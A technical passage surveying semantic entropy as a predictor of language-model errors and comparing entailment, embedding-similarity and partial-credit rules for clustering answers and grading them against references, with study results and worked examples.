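If a model's answers to a question vary in meaning, any one of them is probably wrong. Both studies tested this by using semantic entropy to predict errors. Their main score was the AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC used earlier for entailment scores. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect predictor scores 1.

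Kuhn and colleagues used about 8,000 questions from each dataset. The largest OPT model they tested, with 30 billion parameters, answered the TriviaQA questions without a supporting passage and the CoQA questions given the relevant passage. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA.

The number of clusters alone shows part of this. On TriviaQA, the ten answers formed 1.89 clusters on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. On CoQA, the averages were 1.27 and 1.77. As a predictor, the number of clusters had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA.

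Length-adjusted entropy without clustering reached 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on CoQA, and semantic entropy improved on it modestly, by less than three points. The small gain is perhaps unsurprising for TriviaQA, where most answers are single words or short phrases that leave little room for paraphrase.

All of these scores also depend on which answers count as wrong, which Kuhn and colleagues decided using ROUGE-L. They checked 200 answers per dataset by hand and found that the ROUGE-L rule had graded 96% of them correctly on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA. They also repeated the analysis with exact match, which is stricter. On TriviaQA, the model's measured accuracy fell from 50.6% to 39.4%, but the AUROC of semantic entropy stayed at 0.83. On CoQA, whose reference answers are often longer, the AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.67.

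The choice of estimator also affects the results. Aichberger and colleagues reran the comparison with OPT models and ten answers per question, counting an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was at least 0.5. They added TruthfulQA, a set of about 800 questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The table compares the AUROC of the 2023 estimator and one that weights clusters by probability.

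| Dataset | 2.7 billion parameters, 2023 estimator | 2.7 billion parameters, weighted | 30 billion parameters, 2023 estimator | 30 billion parameters, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.781 | 0.804 | 0.817 | 0.831 |
| CoQA | 0.717 | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.767 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.405 | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.864 |

The correction adds one to three points on the two original datasets, about as much as clustering itself had added. On TruthfulQA, where the answers are full sentences, the 2023 estimator did worse than guessing, while the weighted one did well. Both estimators used the same kind of sampled answers and the same two-way check, so the clusters did not cause the poor result.

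### The 2024 study

Farquhar and colleagues narrowed the claim about what semantic entropy detects. They use "confabulation" for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may sometimes give the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and at other times the wrong answer, KRAS G12D. Semantic entropy is suited to errors of this kind, but not to errors that a model makes consistently, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception.

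They tested six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five datasets, for 30 combinations. The datasets covered trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, real search queries and elementary mathematics, with 400 test questions from each. The models answered in full sentences, without supporting passages. They used GPT-3.5 to test entailment and GPT-4 to grade correctness by answering yes or no to whether the answer meant the same as the reference.

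Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal states. The classifier did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions. The average for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

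The lead over ordinary entropy was about ten points, much more than in 2023. Longer answers are a plausible reason, because a sentence can be worded in many more ways than a name, so ordinary entropy picks up more variation unrelated to meaning. But the entailment tester, the estimator and the grader also changed, so we can't tell from the two studies how much each change contributed.

Full sentences also brought more borderline cases. For the question about BSkyB, a model answered "1 October 1998". The paper prints three sampled answers, two with the full date and one with only the year. The two-way check put the year in a separate cluster. These three answers alone would give a semantic entropy of 0.64, although they are all compatible. The researchers list this case as a false alarm.

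For longer texts, they used a looser rule, under which two answers counted as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. GPT-4 wrote short biographies of 21 people, which the researchers split into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim might answer and gave three new answers to each. The researchers computed semantic entropy over the new answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the six questions. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

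The looser rule would put "1998" and "1 October 1998" together, which removes the false alarm. But it is not an equivalence relation, because "1998" would also match "5 March 1998", which contradicts "1 October 1998". The clusters can therefore depend on which answer comes first, even if every entailment judgment is correct.

### How semantic entropy has fared since

OPT and the chat models of the 2024 study are now several generations old, so 0.83 and 0.790 are weak evidence of how well semantic entropy works on a current model. The method is still widely used, mostly as a baseline. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) still uses the original DeBERTa classifier and the count-based estimator, with 25 answers per prompt. It adapts them to single claims by sorting the answers into those that entail the claim, those that contradict it and those that do neither. This requires checking entailment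 in only one direction and gives at most three clusters.

Later tests have given mixed results. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined whether methods of this kind had looked good only because ROUGE-L graded the answers. It replaced ROUGE-L with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to grade answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to questions from three datasets. When the prompts contained no example answers, the average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama and fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral. The alternatives were less stable. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds its own answer, fell from 0.737 to 0.570 for Mistral. Under the new grader, semantic entropy had the highest average AUROC of the six methods for both models.

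The same study found that very simple predictors, such as the average length of the sampled answers, could match or beat semantic entropy. If wrong answers tend to be longer, a method can predict errors fairly well without measuring meaning. A high AUROC is therefore not good evidence that the clusters are correct.

Semantic entropy works much better on some types of question than on others. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on Llama 3.1 8B with 20 sampled answers per question. Both the probability-based and count-based forms of semantic entropy were among the best methods on TriviaQA and on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Semantic entropy did poorly on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that was difficult even for the best models of 2024. Discarding the SimpleQA answers with the highest count-based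 entropy did not make the remaining ones more accurate. Xia and colleagues suggest that the method fails when a model knows too little about the subject. But the same small model graded the answers, so some of the grades may be wrong.

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports an even wider range. For one of the models it tested, the AUROC of semantic entropy ran from 0.45 on GSM8K to 0.75 on TriviaQA. The count-based version scored higher on all eight datasets, from 0.53 to 0.76, so using token probabilities did not help there. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.595 for semantic entropy alone and 0.825 for the best run of its own method, which combines 31 signals, including semantic entropy. Papers that introduce a rival method have some incentive to choose conditions that suit it. But *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison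 of 16 methods on 17 datasets, also found that a method's performance depends on the task and the model.

### Meanings that ten answers miss

Some later work concerns the small number of samples. If a model has 20 equally likely answers to a question, the true semantic entropy is log 20, or 3.0. Ten samples can form at most ten clusters, so the count-based estimate cannot exceed log 10, or 2.3. More generally, the estimate tends to be too low because it gives no probability to meanings that did not appear in the samples.

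McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed this on five models and four datasets, using estimates from 100 samples as the standard. They borrowed a remedy from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. Many clusters with a single answer suggest that more sampling would uncover further meanings. If n answers form k clusters, and f₁ of those clusters contain a single answer, one estimate of the total number of meanings is kn/(n − f₁). For example, ten answers in clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1 give an estimate of 4 × 10/8 = 5 meanings, one more than the sample shows.

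They combined this with a second estimate, based on entailment probabilities, and used the result to correct the entropy. The corrected entropy was closer to the 100-sample standard for every model and dataset. But the estimated number of meanings predicted errors better than any version of semantic entropy. This fits the 2023 observation that the number of clusters was a reasonable predictor. *SENECA* (2026) proposes another correction for small samples.

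These corrections take the clusters as given. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments*, analyse the harder case in which the test for sameness of meaning makes errors at known rates. They prove limits on how quickly any estimate can approach the true semantic entropy as the data grow. In the worst case, estimates converge more slowly when the answers can have more meanings.

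Another remedy is to search for the missing meanings. Aichberger and colleagues take a model's first answer, find the words that matter most to its meaning, replace one of them with a likely alternative and let the model continue from there. They then weight the results to correct for the substitution. On CoQA, ten answers produced this way formed 74% more clusters than ten ordinary samples. In their example from TruthfulQA, the question is when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. The model first answered 4 July 1776, which is marked wrong in the dataset, and five further samples gave the same date. The altered answers gave five other dates, beginning with 2 August 1776.

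Other researchers measure degrees of similarity between answers instead of sorting them into separate clusters. One such method, kernel language entropy, shared the top ranks with the estimates of the number of meanings in tests by McCabe and colleagues. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes several methods of this kind and combines differences in meaning with token probabilities. It notes that errors a model makes consistently and confidently are still hard to detect. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, even a two-way check that makes no mistakes will put all ten answers in one cluster, and semantic entropy will be zero.

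## Where clustering by mutual entailment breaks down

The clustering algorithm compares each new answer with only the first member of each existing cluster. This shortcut is safe if the classifier's judgments of sameness are transitive, as true sameness of meaning is. They may not be, and when they aren't, the clusters depend on which answer comes first.

### Inconsistent verdicts

Suppose the question is how many people attended a concert, and a model gives three answers: "about 900" (A), "nearly 1,000" (B) and "about 1,000" (C). A slightly lenient classifier might match A with B and B with C, but not A with C.

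If the algorithm starts from A, B joins A's cluster, and C opens a second cluster because it doesn't match A. The clusters hold 2/3 and 1/3 of the answers, so the count-based semantic entropy is 0.64. If the algorithm starts from B, A and C both match B, so there is one cluster and the entropy is 0. The model can therefore look uncertain or perfectly confident depending on the starting answer, even though the answers and verdicts are the same.

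| Order of the answers | Clusters | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A first | A and B; C | 0.64 |
| B first | A, B and C | 0 |
| C first | B and C; A | 0.64 |

At least one of the three verdicts must be wrong, but the verdicts alone don't show which. Comparing every pair doesn't solve the problem either. An evaluator could join all answers connected by a chain of matches. The result would then be the same in every order, but "about 900" and "about 1,000" would be in the same cluster. Requiring a new answer to match every member of a cluster always gives two clusters here, but which one B joins still depends on the order.

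Kuhn and colleagues noticed no problem in practice, because the matches they inspected usually looked clear-cut. This is plausible for names and short phrases but less so for approximate amounts. A better classifier would help but might not solve the problem, because textual entailment itself is not transitive.

Grading one answer against one reference involves no clusters, but the inconsistency can still affect the grades. If C is the reference, the check marks B right and A wrong, even though it also treats A and B as the same answer.

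### The date and the year

In the BSkyB example, the strict check separated one answer that gave only the year from two that gave the full date. The classifier was arguably right to separate them, but the result was a false alarm. Farquhar and colleagues attribute it to overly sensitive clustering, and say the distinction would matter in some contexts but probably not in this one.

Ordinary entropy did not flag this question, even though merging answers can only lower entropy. This is probably because each measure needs its own threshold. A value of 0.64 is unremarkable when every rewording counts as a new outcome, but it is high when answers are merged by meaning, because a confident model should then score close to zero.

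The check worked as defined. Part of the problem is the wording of the question, since "when" leaves the required precision open. If the question were "in what year?", the day would be surplus detail, and if it were "on what date?", the year alone would be incomplete. But even asking for the year might not help. With the question placed in front of both answers, one answer still includes the day, which the year alone doesn't entail.

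Mutual entailment tests whether two answers give the same information, but a measure of uncertainty should respond mainly to disagreement. The three BSkyB answers are consistent with each other. Differences in detail can be a sign of ignorance, since a model that doesn't know the day may give only the year. But a model guessing the day would probably have given different days, and here both full dates agree.

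An evaluator also can't assume that the check will always separate answers that differ in detail, or always merge them. In another example from the same table, the question is which sector of construction includes refineries and power generation. Two sampled answers gave the industrial sector and one gave the heavy industrial sector. The check put all three in one cluster, even though "heavy industrial" is more specific than "industrial", just as the full date is more specific than the year.

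### Nonsensical answers

Entailment is a relation between texts that could be true, so the check needs answers that make sense. When Kuhn and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to 1.5 on CoQA, many answers became jumbles of words from the passage. The researchers labelled 100 of the check's results by hand and found that 61% were correct, compared with over 92% at lower temperatures.

With 100 cases the standard error is about 5 points, so the fall is far too large to be chance. The classifier has no label for meaningless text, so it has to label it as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Jumbles drawn from one passage also share many words, which may trigger the word-overlap shortcut that classifiers learn from MNLI. At high temperatures, semantic entropy predicted errors on CoQA less well than length-adjusted entropy computed without clusters. The probabilities of the nonsensical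 answers still gave some indication of whether the model was right, but the clusters had become unreliable.

This problem mostly concerns sampling settings. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, but drew each token only from the 50 most likely and, within those, from the smallest group of top tokens that together held 90% of the probability. These limits remove most of the improbable tokens that make a sentence incoherent.

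### Long answers

Checking whole texts for mutual entailment can fail on long answers, even coherent ones. Two texts entail each other only if every claim in each follows from the other, so one extra fact in either text separates them. If each text makes ten claims, and each claim independently has a 95% chance of following from the other text, all 20 will follow only about 36% of the time.

The actual odds are often worse, because long answers differ in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues considered regenerating the sentences of a biography and found that a new sentence might describe the person's family where the old one described a profession. Such sentences don't entail each other even if both are true. The check would record uncertainty about the facts when the model was only uncertain about which fact to mention next.

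Once every answer has its own cluster, semantic entropy also stops distinguishing between degrees of disagreement. Ten answers in ten clusters score log 10, or about 2.3, whether they differ in a minor detail or in everything. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman report in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* that the measure works less well as models write longer answers, even when each answer is a single sentence. They attribute this to the measure ignoring how similar the answers within a cluster are and how far apart the clusters are. Their alternative scores the similarity between answers directly. In tests by McCabe and colleagues, it ranked sixth of eleven methods at detecting wrong answers, ahead of standard semantic entropy.

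In the 2024 study, the researchers addressed this problem with the claim-by-claim method they used for the biographies. For each question, the method clusters three new answers together with the original claim. The researchers agreed with the model's lists of claims in every case. They prompted the model to write varied questions, avoid yes/no questions and not give away the specific facts in the claim. They prompted for answers in as few words as possible.

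For example, suppose the claim is that an architect was born in Lyon. One question might ask where the architect was born, and the new answers might be "Lyon", "Lyon" and "Marseille". The claim and the two matching answers form one cluster and "Marseille" forms another, giving an entropy of 0.56. The maximum for four texts is log 4, or 1.39. Including the original claim ties the score to that claim and helps reveal when the model's answers are based on an unintended reading of a question.

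This replaces one unworkable comparison of long texts with many comparisons of short ones, but it moves some of the difficulty to writing the questions. Farquhar and colleagues name question writing as the main source of errors, because the questions sometimes missed obvious aspects of a claim. They also set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", because matching refusals would otherwise count as agreement and lower the entropy.

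### The looser rule

For these short comparisons, Farquhar and colleagues used their looser rule, which requires entailment in at least one direction and contradiction in neither. It gives a different result from the strict rule only when one answer entails the other and the reverse direction is neutral, as is typical when one answer is more detailed than the other.

With the looser check, the order of the answers can matter even when every entailment label is correct. Suppose one of the four texts gives only the year 1998 and the other three give different dates in that year. If the vague text comes first, all three dates join its cluster and the entropy is 0. If it comes later, it joins one date, the other two stay separate, and the entropy is 1.04. Under the strict check, order matters in this way only if the classifier makes an error or the answers include a chain of near-equivalents.

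An evaluator could reduce the problem by clustering the most precise answers first, though that requires a way to rank answers by precision. If the evaluator controls the prompt, it is simpler to ask for equally precise answers.

### Measuring similarity instead

Several researchers have proposed dropping entailment and measuring similarity. Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, argue that the strict check overstates uncertainty because minor differences in wording or extra correct information can break a match. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers from a model trained to give similar sentences similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings e₁ and e₂ is

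cos(e₁, e₂) = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Their uncertainty score is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs of sampled answers. It uses no clusters, so neither transitivity nor the order of the answers matters.

Their case against entailment includes three pairs of answers that DeBERTa failed to match.

| Topic | One answer | The other answer | Cosine |
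|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondria | produce energy for the cells | provides energy to cells in the body | 0.974 |
| Heated ice | will eventually boil after becoming water | melts into water before boiling | 0.893 |
| Mammals | are warm-blooded and have hair or fur | (like humans and dogs) are warm-blooded creatures with hair | 0.927 |

The ice answers describe the same sequence of events, so each entails the other and the classifier made a mistake. The mammal answers differ in whether they mention fur, but they should also pass given the ordinary knowledge that fur is a kind of hair and that humans and dogs are mammals. The mitochondria answers differ the most, because "in the body" narrows the claim slightly and providing energy isn't quite the same as producing it. Still, few readers would call them different answers to a question about what mitochondria do. The examples are therefore better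 evidence against this classifier than against mutual entailment, and a stronger entailment tester might match all three pairs.

All three pairs in the table have nearly the same meaning. Their high cosines are informative only if pairs with different meanings score lower, and the table includes no such pairs.

Grewal and colleagues compared how well the two methods predict errors, using five sampled answers per question from three models. On NQ-open, they set each method's threshold to maximize the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. An answer was accepted if the method rated the model as confident enough to rely on.

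| Model | Right answers accepted, similarity | Right answers accepted, entailment | Wrong answers accepted, similarity | Wrong answers accepted, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.7% | 65.4% | 26.1% | 16.6% |
| Phi 3.5 | 75.7% | 66.7% | 22.0% | 17.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.5% | 55.7% | 32.9% | 22.6% |

Similarity accepted a larger share of right answers than semantic entropy did, but also a larger share of wrong ones. The difference between the two shares grew by about 3, 4 and 7 points, a real but modest gain. Grewal and colleagues argue that semantic entropy accepted fewer right answers because it overstates uncertainty. But part of the gap between the methods comes from where each threshold fell, since a more lenient threshold would raise both shares for semantic entropy too. They also graded correctness with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3, so some of the labels are wrong.

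### Comparing the clusters with people's

Testing a clustering method directly, rather than by how well it predicts errors, requires someone to sort the answers by hand. McCabe and colleagues built such a test from 131 questions that each have several correct answers, such as a request to name a piece by Beethoven. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning.

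Three scores measured how well the method's clusters matched a person's. Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs that both put in the same cluster or both put in different clusters. The Fowlkes–Mallows index is √(PR), where P is the share of pairs the method put together that the person also put together, and R is the share of pairs the person put together that the method also put together. Normalized mutual information measures how much one set of clusters reveals about the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

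A single score could mislead here. Suppose ten answers name nine different pieces, so only one of the 45 pairs belongs together. A method that misses this pair and wrongly joins another still has a pairwise agreement of 43/45, or 96%, but its Fowlkes–Mallows index is 0 because it found no correct match.

Across the three measures, a newer DeBERTa classifier that saw only the answers did roughly as well as GPT-4o-mini, which also saw the question. This is surprising, since a bare answer can be unclear without its question. Perhaps the answers were complete enough to understand on their own, and leaving out the question also avoids adding the same words to both answers being compared. McCabe and colleagues also tested embedding methods, but chose the classifier for the rest of their study because it performed comparably to GPT-4o-mini at a lower cost.

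They also point out that clustering errors can hide the error from using a small sample. Semantic entropy estimated from a small sample tends to be too low, while a check that misses many matches raises it. The two errors may partly cancel, so an estimate close to the true entropy doesn't show that the clusters are right.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) still clusters the answers, but uses embeddings to do so. The method embeds each answer together with its question and tries different numbers of clusters, each centred on an actual answer. It discards any grouping in which a cluster is too spread out, then chooses among the rest by weighing how compact the clusters are against how far apart they are. It then calculates entropy from the probabilities of the answers in each cluster, as before.

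The researchers tested the method with four older models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on five datasets. It had the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of the 20 model-dataset pairs and beat standard semantic entropy in 16. But its average lead over semantic entropy was only 0.005, while the reported standard deviation of each score was between 0.02 and 0.04.

Even that small lead may come from tuning. For each model and dataset, Raveendran and colleagues tried 450 combinations of two thresholds and kept the one that best predicted errors on graded answers, which standard semantic entropy does not need. They also did not compare their clusters with human-made ones, so the results show that embeddings can replace entailment for predicting errors, but not that embeddings group answers more accurately.

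The method as described puts all the answers in one cluster only if their embeddings are practically identical, and otherwise splits them into at least two. A model that sometimes answers "Paris" and sometimes "It's Paris" would therefore get a positive entropy, which is the error that semantic entropy was meant to remove.

### What similarity loses

Two sentences can use nearly the same words about the same topic and still contradict each other. "The service launched in 1998" and "The service launched in 1999" differ by one digit, and adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning without changing its topic. An entailment tester can label such pairs as contradictions, though it sometimes applies the label wrongly. Cosine similarity only measures how alike two sentences are, so a contradictory pair can score highly.

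An uncertainty score based on cosine similarity can be lower for a model that contradicts itself than for one that only rephrases its answer. Suppose the two launch sentences have a cosine of 0.97, an assumed value but a plausible one for sentences so alike. If a model answers 1998 three times and 1999 twice, six of the ten pairs of answers are mismatched, and its uncertainty score is 0.018. If a model gives one of the ice answers three times and the other twice, six of the ten pairs are again mismatched, but their cosine is 0.893 and the score is 0.064, more than three times as high.

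String overlap has the same fault, and the method of Nguyen and colleagues worked best when it measured similarity with ROUGE-L. "The target of sotorasib is KRAS G12C" and "The target of sotorasib is KRAS G12D" share six of their seven words in order, so their ROUGE-L score is 0.86, even though only the first is correct.

SVAMP, the set of elementary word problems, offers a partial test of how much this matters in practice, because its answers are numbers. Raveendran and colleagues' method trailed semantic entropy there for three of the four models, which fits the idea that embeddings blur numerical differences. The gaps were at most 0.014, however, so this is weak evidence. A better test would mix true paraphrases with pairs of answers that differ only in a number, a name or a negation, and count how often each method groups the paraphrases and separates the other pairs.

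## Matching a reference: one direction, two directions or partial credit

When an evaluator clusters a model's answers, no answer is the standard for the others, so it makes sense to require entailment in both directions. In grading, the reference is the standard. An answer can fail the two-way check because it contains more information than the reference or because it contains less, and an evaluator may want to accept one kind of answer and reject the other.

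### Four rules

The question "Where is the TV show The Curse of Oak Island filmed?" comes from Natural Questions, the collection of search queries that NQ-open is derived from. The reference answer is "Oak Island". Yao and Barbosa discuss a more detailed answer, which adds that Oak Island is a small island off the coast of Nova Scotia, Canada, and a vaguer one, "Nova Scotia, Canada". The table shows the results of applying four rules to these two answers and to a wrong one, "Vancouver Island".

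| Rule | More detailed answer | Vaguer answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both directions | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Answer entails reference | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Reference entails answer | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Either direction | accepts | accepts | rejects |

All four rules accept a paraphrase such as "It's filmed on Oak Island".

The outcomes in the table depend on background knowledge. "Oak Island" entails "Nova Scotia" only for a reader who knows where the island is. But that reader could also infer the more detailed answer from the reference, and then the two-way check would accept it. An entailment tester's results may therefore differ from the table, depending on how much geography it uses in each comparison.

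Each one-way rule accepts some bad answers. "Answer entails reference" ignores whatever the answer adds, so it would accept "Oak Island, off the coast of Scotland". "Reference entails answer" would accept "somewhere on Earth" because it ignores whatever the answer leaves out. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for web-searching agents, gives two examples of hedging that it counts as failures but the either-direction rule would accept. One agent names "Brazil and Italy" as the winner of the 1994 World Cup, which entails the reference, "Brazil". Another gives the capital of Australia as "Canberra or Sydney", which the reference, "Canberra", entails.

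The either-direction rule can also reject a correct answer. Suppose the crew films mostly in summer and a model answers "in Nova Scotia, mostly in summer". This answer gives the place less precisely than the reference does and adds a detail about the time, so neither text entails the other.

### Equivalence with a direction

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, defined answer equivalence so that the order of the two answers matters. A candidate answer can stand in for the reference if it meets two conditions, given the question and the passage:

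- It contains all the relevant information in the reference, and possibly more.
- It adds nothing misleading and no excessive superfluous information.

One question asks why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species. The reference answer is "location", and the candidate answer is that Warsaw lies in the border region of several floral regions. The candidate passes, although its token F1 is only 0.14. Another question asks what, besides many sunny days, is typical of the weather in Southern California. The reference is "infrequent rain" and the candidate is "rain". The candidate fails because it omits "infrequent", although its token F1 is 0.67.

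The first condition resembles the rule that the answer must entail the reference, but the word "relevant" makes it more lenient. A candidate that omits irrelevant or misleading parts of the reference still gets full credit, even though it may not entail the whole reference. The second condition goes beyond entailment, and no one-way test can enforce it, because the answer entails the reference whether its additions are true or false.

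Bulian and colleagues asked raters up to four yes/no questions about each pair of answers. They first asked whether the two answers were completely different, then whether the second conveyed at least the same information as the first, without omitting anything important or adding anything misleading. If it didn't, they asked whether it removed important information and whether it added misleading or superfluous information. A pair counted as equivalent if the raters answered no to the first question and yes to the second.

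One dataset contains 23,260 ratings of answers to SQuAD questions, all for candidates that exact match had rejected. The raters judged 55% of these candidates equivalent to the reference answer. When two raters judged the same candidate and reference, they agreed 92% of the time.

Bulian and colleagues used these ratings to train BEM, the small classifier that Kamalloo and colleagues later tested. On held-out pairs, BEM matched the raters' judgments 89.7% of the time, compared with 82.9% for token F1 at the threshold that worked best on the training data. A symmetric version of BEM, in which swapping the answers makes no difference, reached only 84.6%. Ignoring direction therefore lowered agreement by about five points, much more than the 1.4-point drop from withholding the question in a separate comparison.

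BEM was trained only on candidate answers copied from a passage, where an added detail is usually true. As a result, when Bulian and colleagues tried it on model-generated answers, it tended to accept extra details, such as a middle name or a more precise date, that might have been made up.

### Accepting either direction

Yao and Barbosa accept an answer if entailment holds in at least one direction. They call an answer "superior" if it entails the reference and "inferior" if the reference entails it, so an equivalent answer is both. GPT-3.5 first rewrites the question and each answer as a statement, then tests entailment in both directions.

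They compared this grader with human labels from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which cover five systems' answers to 3,020 Natural Questions items and 1,938 TriviaQA items. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions answers on which each grader agreed with those labels. Lexical match means exact match for the retrieval system (DPR+FiD) and containment for the other four. The GPT-3.5 judge received the question, the references and the answer, and replied yes or no.

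| Answers from | Lexical match | GPT-3.5 judge | Either-direction entailment | Second human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR+FiD | 89.7 | 93.6 | 92.5 | 96.3 |
| InstructGPT | 84.8 | 84.1 | 90.2 | 96.8 |
| ChatGPT | 80.3 | 82.2 | 88.9 | 95.6 |
| GPT-4 | 82.5 | 80.9 | 90.1 | 96.6 |
| Bing Chat | 82.3 | 69.5 | 88.1 | 95.5 |

On GPT-4's answers, the entailment grader beat lexical match by 7.6 points and the GPT-3.5 judge by 9.2, but was 6.5 points behind a second human. The best of four other prompts raised the judge to 86.0%. On TriviaQA, where answers are mostly names, the gaps were smaller. The entailment grader agreed with the labels on 95.3% of GPT-4's answers, compared with 92.4% for the judge and 91.1% for lexical match.

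These figures don't isolate the effect of the rule. The judge used an older version of GPT-3.5 than the entailment tests did, so part of the lead may come from the newer model. Both versions are also far behind current models.

Yao and Barbosa counted how many of 15,045 Natural Questions answers fell into each group, so all four rules can be applied to the same entailment labels.

| Rule | Answers accepted | Measured accuracy |
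|---|---|---|
| Both directions | 10,061 | 66.9% |
| Answer entails reference | 10,575 | 70.3% |
| Reference entails answer | 11,061 | 73.5% |
| Either direction | 11,575 | 76.9% |

The choice of rule alone changes the average accuracy of the five systems by ten points. Wang and colleagues' labellers accepted about 73% of the answers, close to the average accuracy under the "reference entails answer" rule. False acceptances and false rejections can cancel out in an average, so this close match doesn't show that the rule is the best one.

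The labellers' instructions favoured the either-direction rule. Labellers were told to accept "Canada" as the place where Oak Island was filmed unless the question required a more specific location. Yao and Barbosa cite these instructions as their reason for accepting vaguer answers. In one of their examples, the question is where the body best absorbs iron, the reference is "in the duodenum", and InstructGPT's answer was the small intestine. The labeller marked it correct. The duodenum is part of the small intestine, so the reference entails the answer.

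Yet the labellers did not accept vaguer answers consistently. When Yao and Barbosa changed their rule to reject answers that were only vaguer than the reference, agreement on GPT-4's answers stayed at 90.1%. Agreement could stay the same only if the labellers had accepted about half of those answers, so that the change corrected as many verdicts as it made wrong. Rejecting vaguer answers lowered agreement from 88.9% to 88.0% for ChatGPT and raised it from 92.5% to 93.1% for DPR+FiD. The 90.1% is therefore good evidence for testing entailment, but little evidence on whether a grader should accept vaguer answers.

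The either-direction rule fails on one case in the same instructions. If a question asks for the names of four people and the answer gives only one, labellers must mark the answer incorrect. But the full list entails the partial answer, so the rule accepts it.

### Partial marks for vaguer answers

Since people accept some vaguer answers and reject others, a grader could give them partial marks. Yao and Barbosa base the mark on how much reasoning connects the reference to the answer. GPT-3.5 lists the steps by which the answer follows from the reference, and flags any step that needs outside information or an assumption. For "Nova Scotia, Canada", the explanation has three steps:

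1. The crew films the show on Oak Island, as the reference states.
2. Oak Island is in Nova Scotia, Canada. This is outside information.
3. Therefore, the crew films the show in Nova Scotia, Canada.

One scoring formula subtracts 10 points for each step, 3 for each piece of outside information and 5 for each assumption. The Oak Island answer scores −33. Alternatively, GPT-3.5 can read the explanation and rate the difficulty of the inference from 1 to 5.

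Both methods had an AUC of 0.91 in predicting whether labellers accepted an answer, compared with 0.78 for token F1. Asking GPT-3.5 for a mark from 1 to 5 without an explanation gave 0.88, so writing out the steps helped slightly. The weights made almost no difference, and leaving out either the steps or the other two terms changed the AUC by less than 0.001.

However, an evaluator can't work out from a score of −33, or from yes/no labels, whether "Nova Scotia" deserves half a mark or a tenth. The number of steps also depends partly on how finely GPT-3.5 happens to divide its explanation.

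Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, avoid this by listing correct answers at several levels of detail in advance. For the question of where Fiona Lewis was born, the levels are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any level. Its informativeness is exp(−λ(i − 1)), where i is the most detailed level it matches, counting from 1 for the most detailed on the list, and λ sets how quickly the score falls. With λ at 0.5, Westcliff-on-Sea scores 1, Essex 0.61 and England 0.37. "Earth" is not listed because they treat an answer as trivial if someone could give it without knowing whom the question is about.

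A language model wrote the extra levels for 12,452 questions, using short descriptions from the Wikidata database. Yona and colleagues checked the answers to 124 questions by hand and found them all factually correct, but 6% of the examples included a trivial answer and 9% had levels in the wrong order.

Counting every level raised measured accuracy by only about 5 points when models answered normally, because they tended to give specific answers even when these were wrong. When asked when the economist Mark Bils was born, ChatGPT gave three different full dates in 1958, the correct year. When a second prompt was used to reduce several sampled answers to what they had in common, here "1958", counting every level raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. Some of that gain may come from guesswork, since a Russian-sounding name is enough to guess that a person was born in Russia.

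Similarity scores could not replace the lists. On one measure, BLEURT, answers that were correct only at a vaguer level averaged 0.28, while wrong answers averaged 0.26.

### Does the answer entail the reference?

Balamurali and Cheng test whether the answer entails the reference and ignore the other direction. This suits chat models' long replies, which nearly always contain something the reference lacks.

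1. Join the question to the answer to form the premise, and join it to the reference to form the hypothesis.
2. Run a DeBERTa classifier trained on 33 datasets, and take the probability e that the premise entails the hypothesis.
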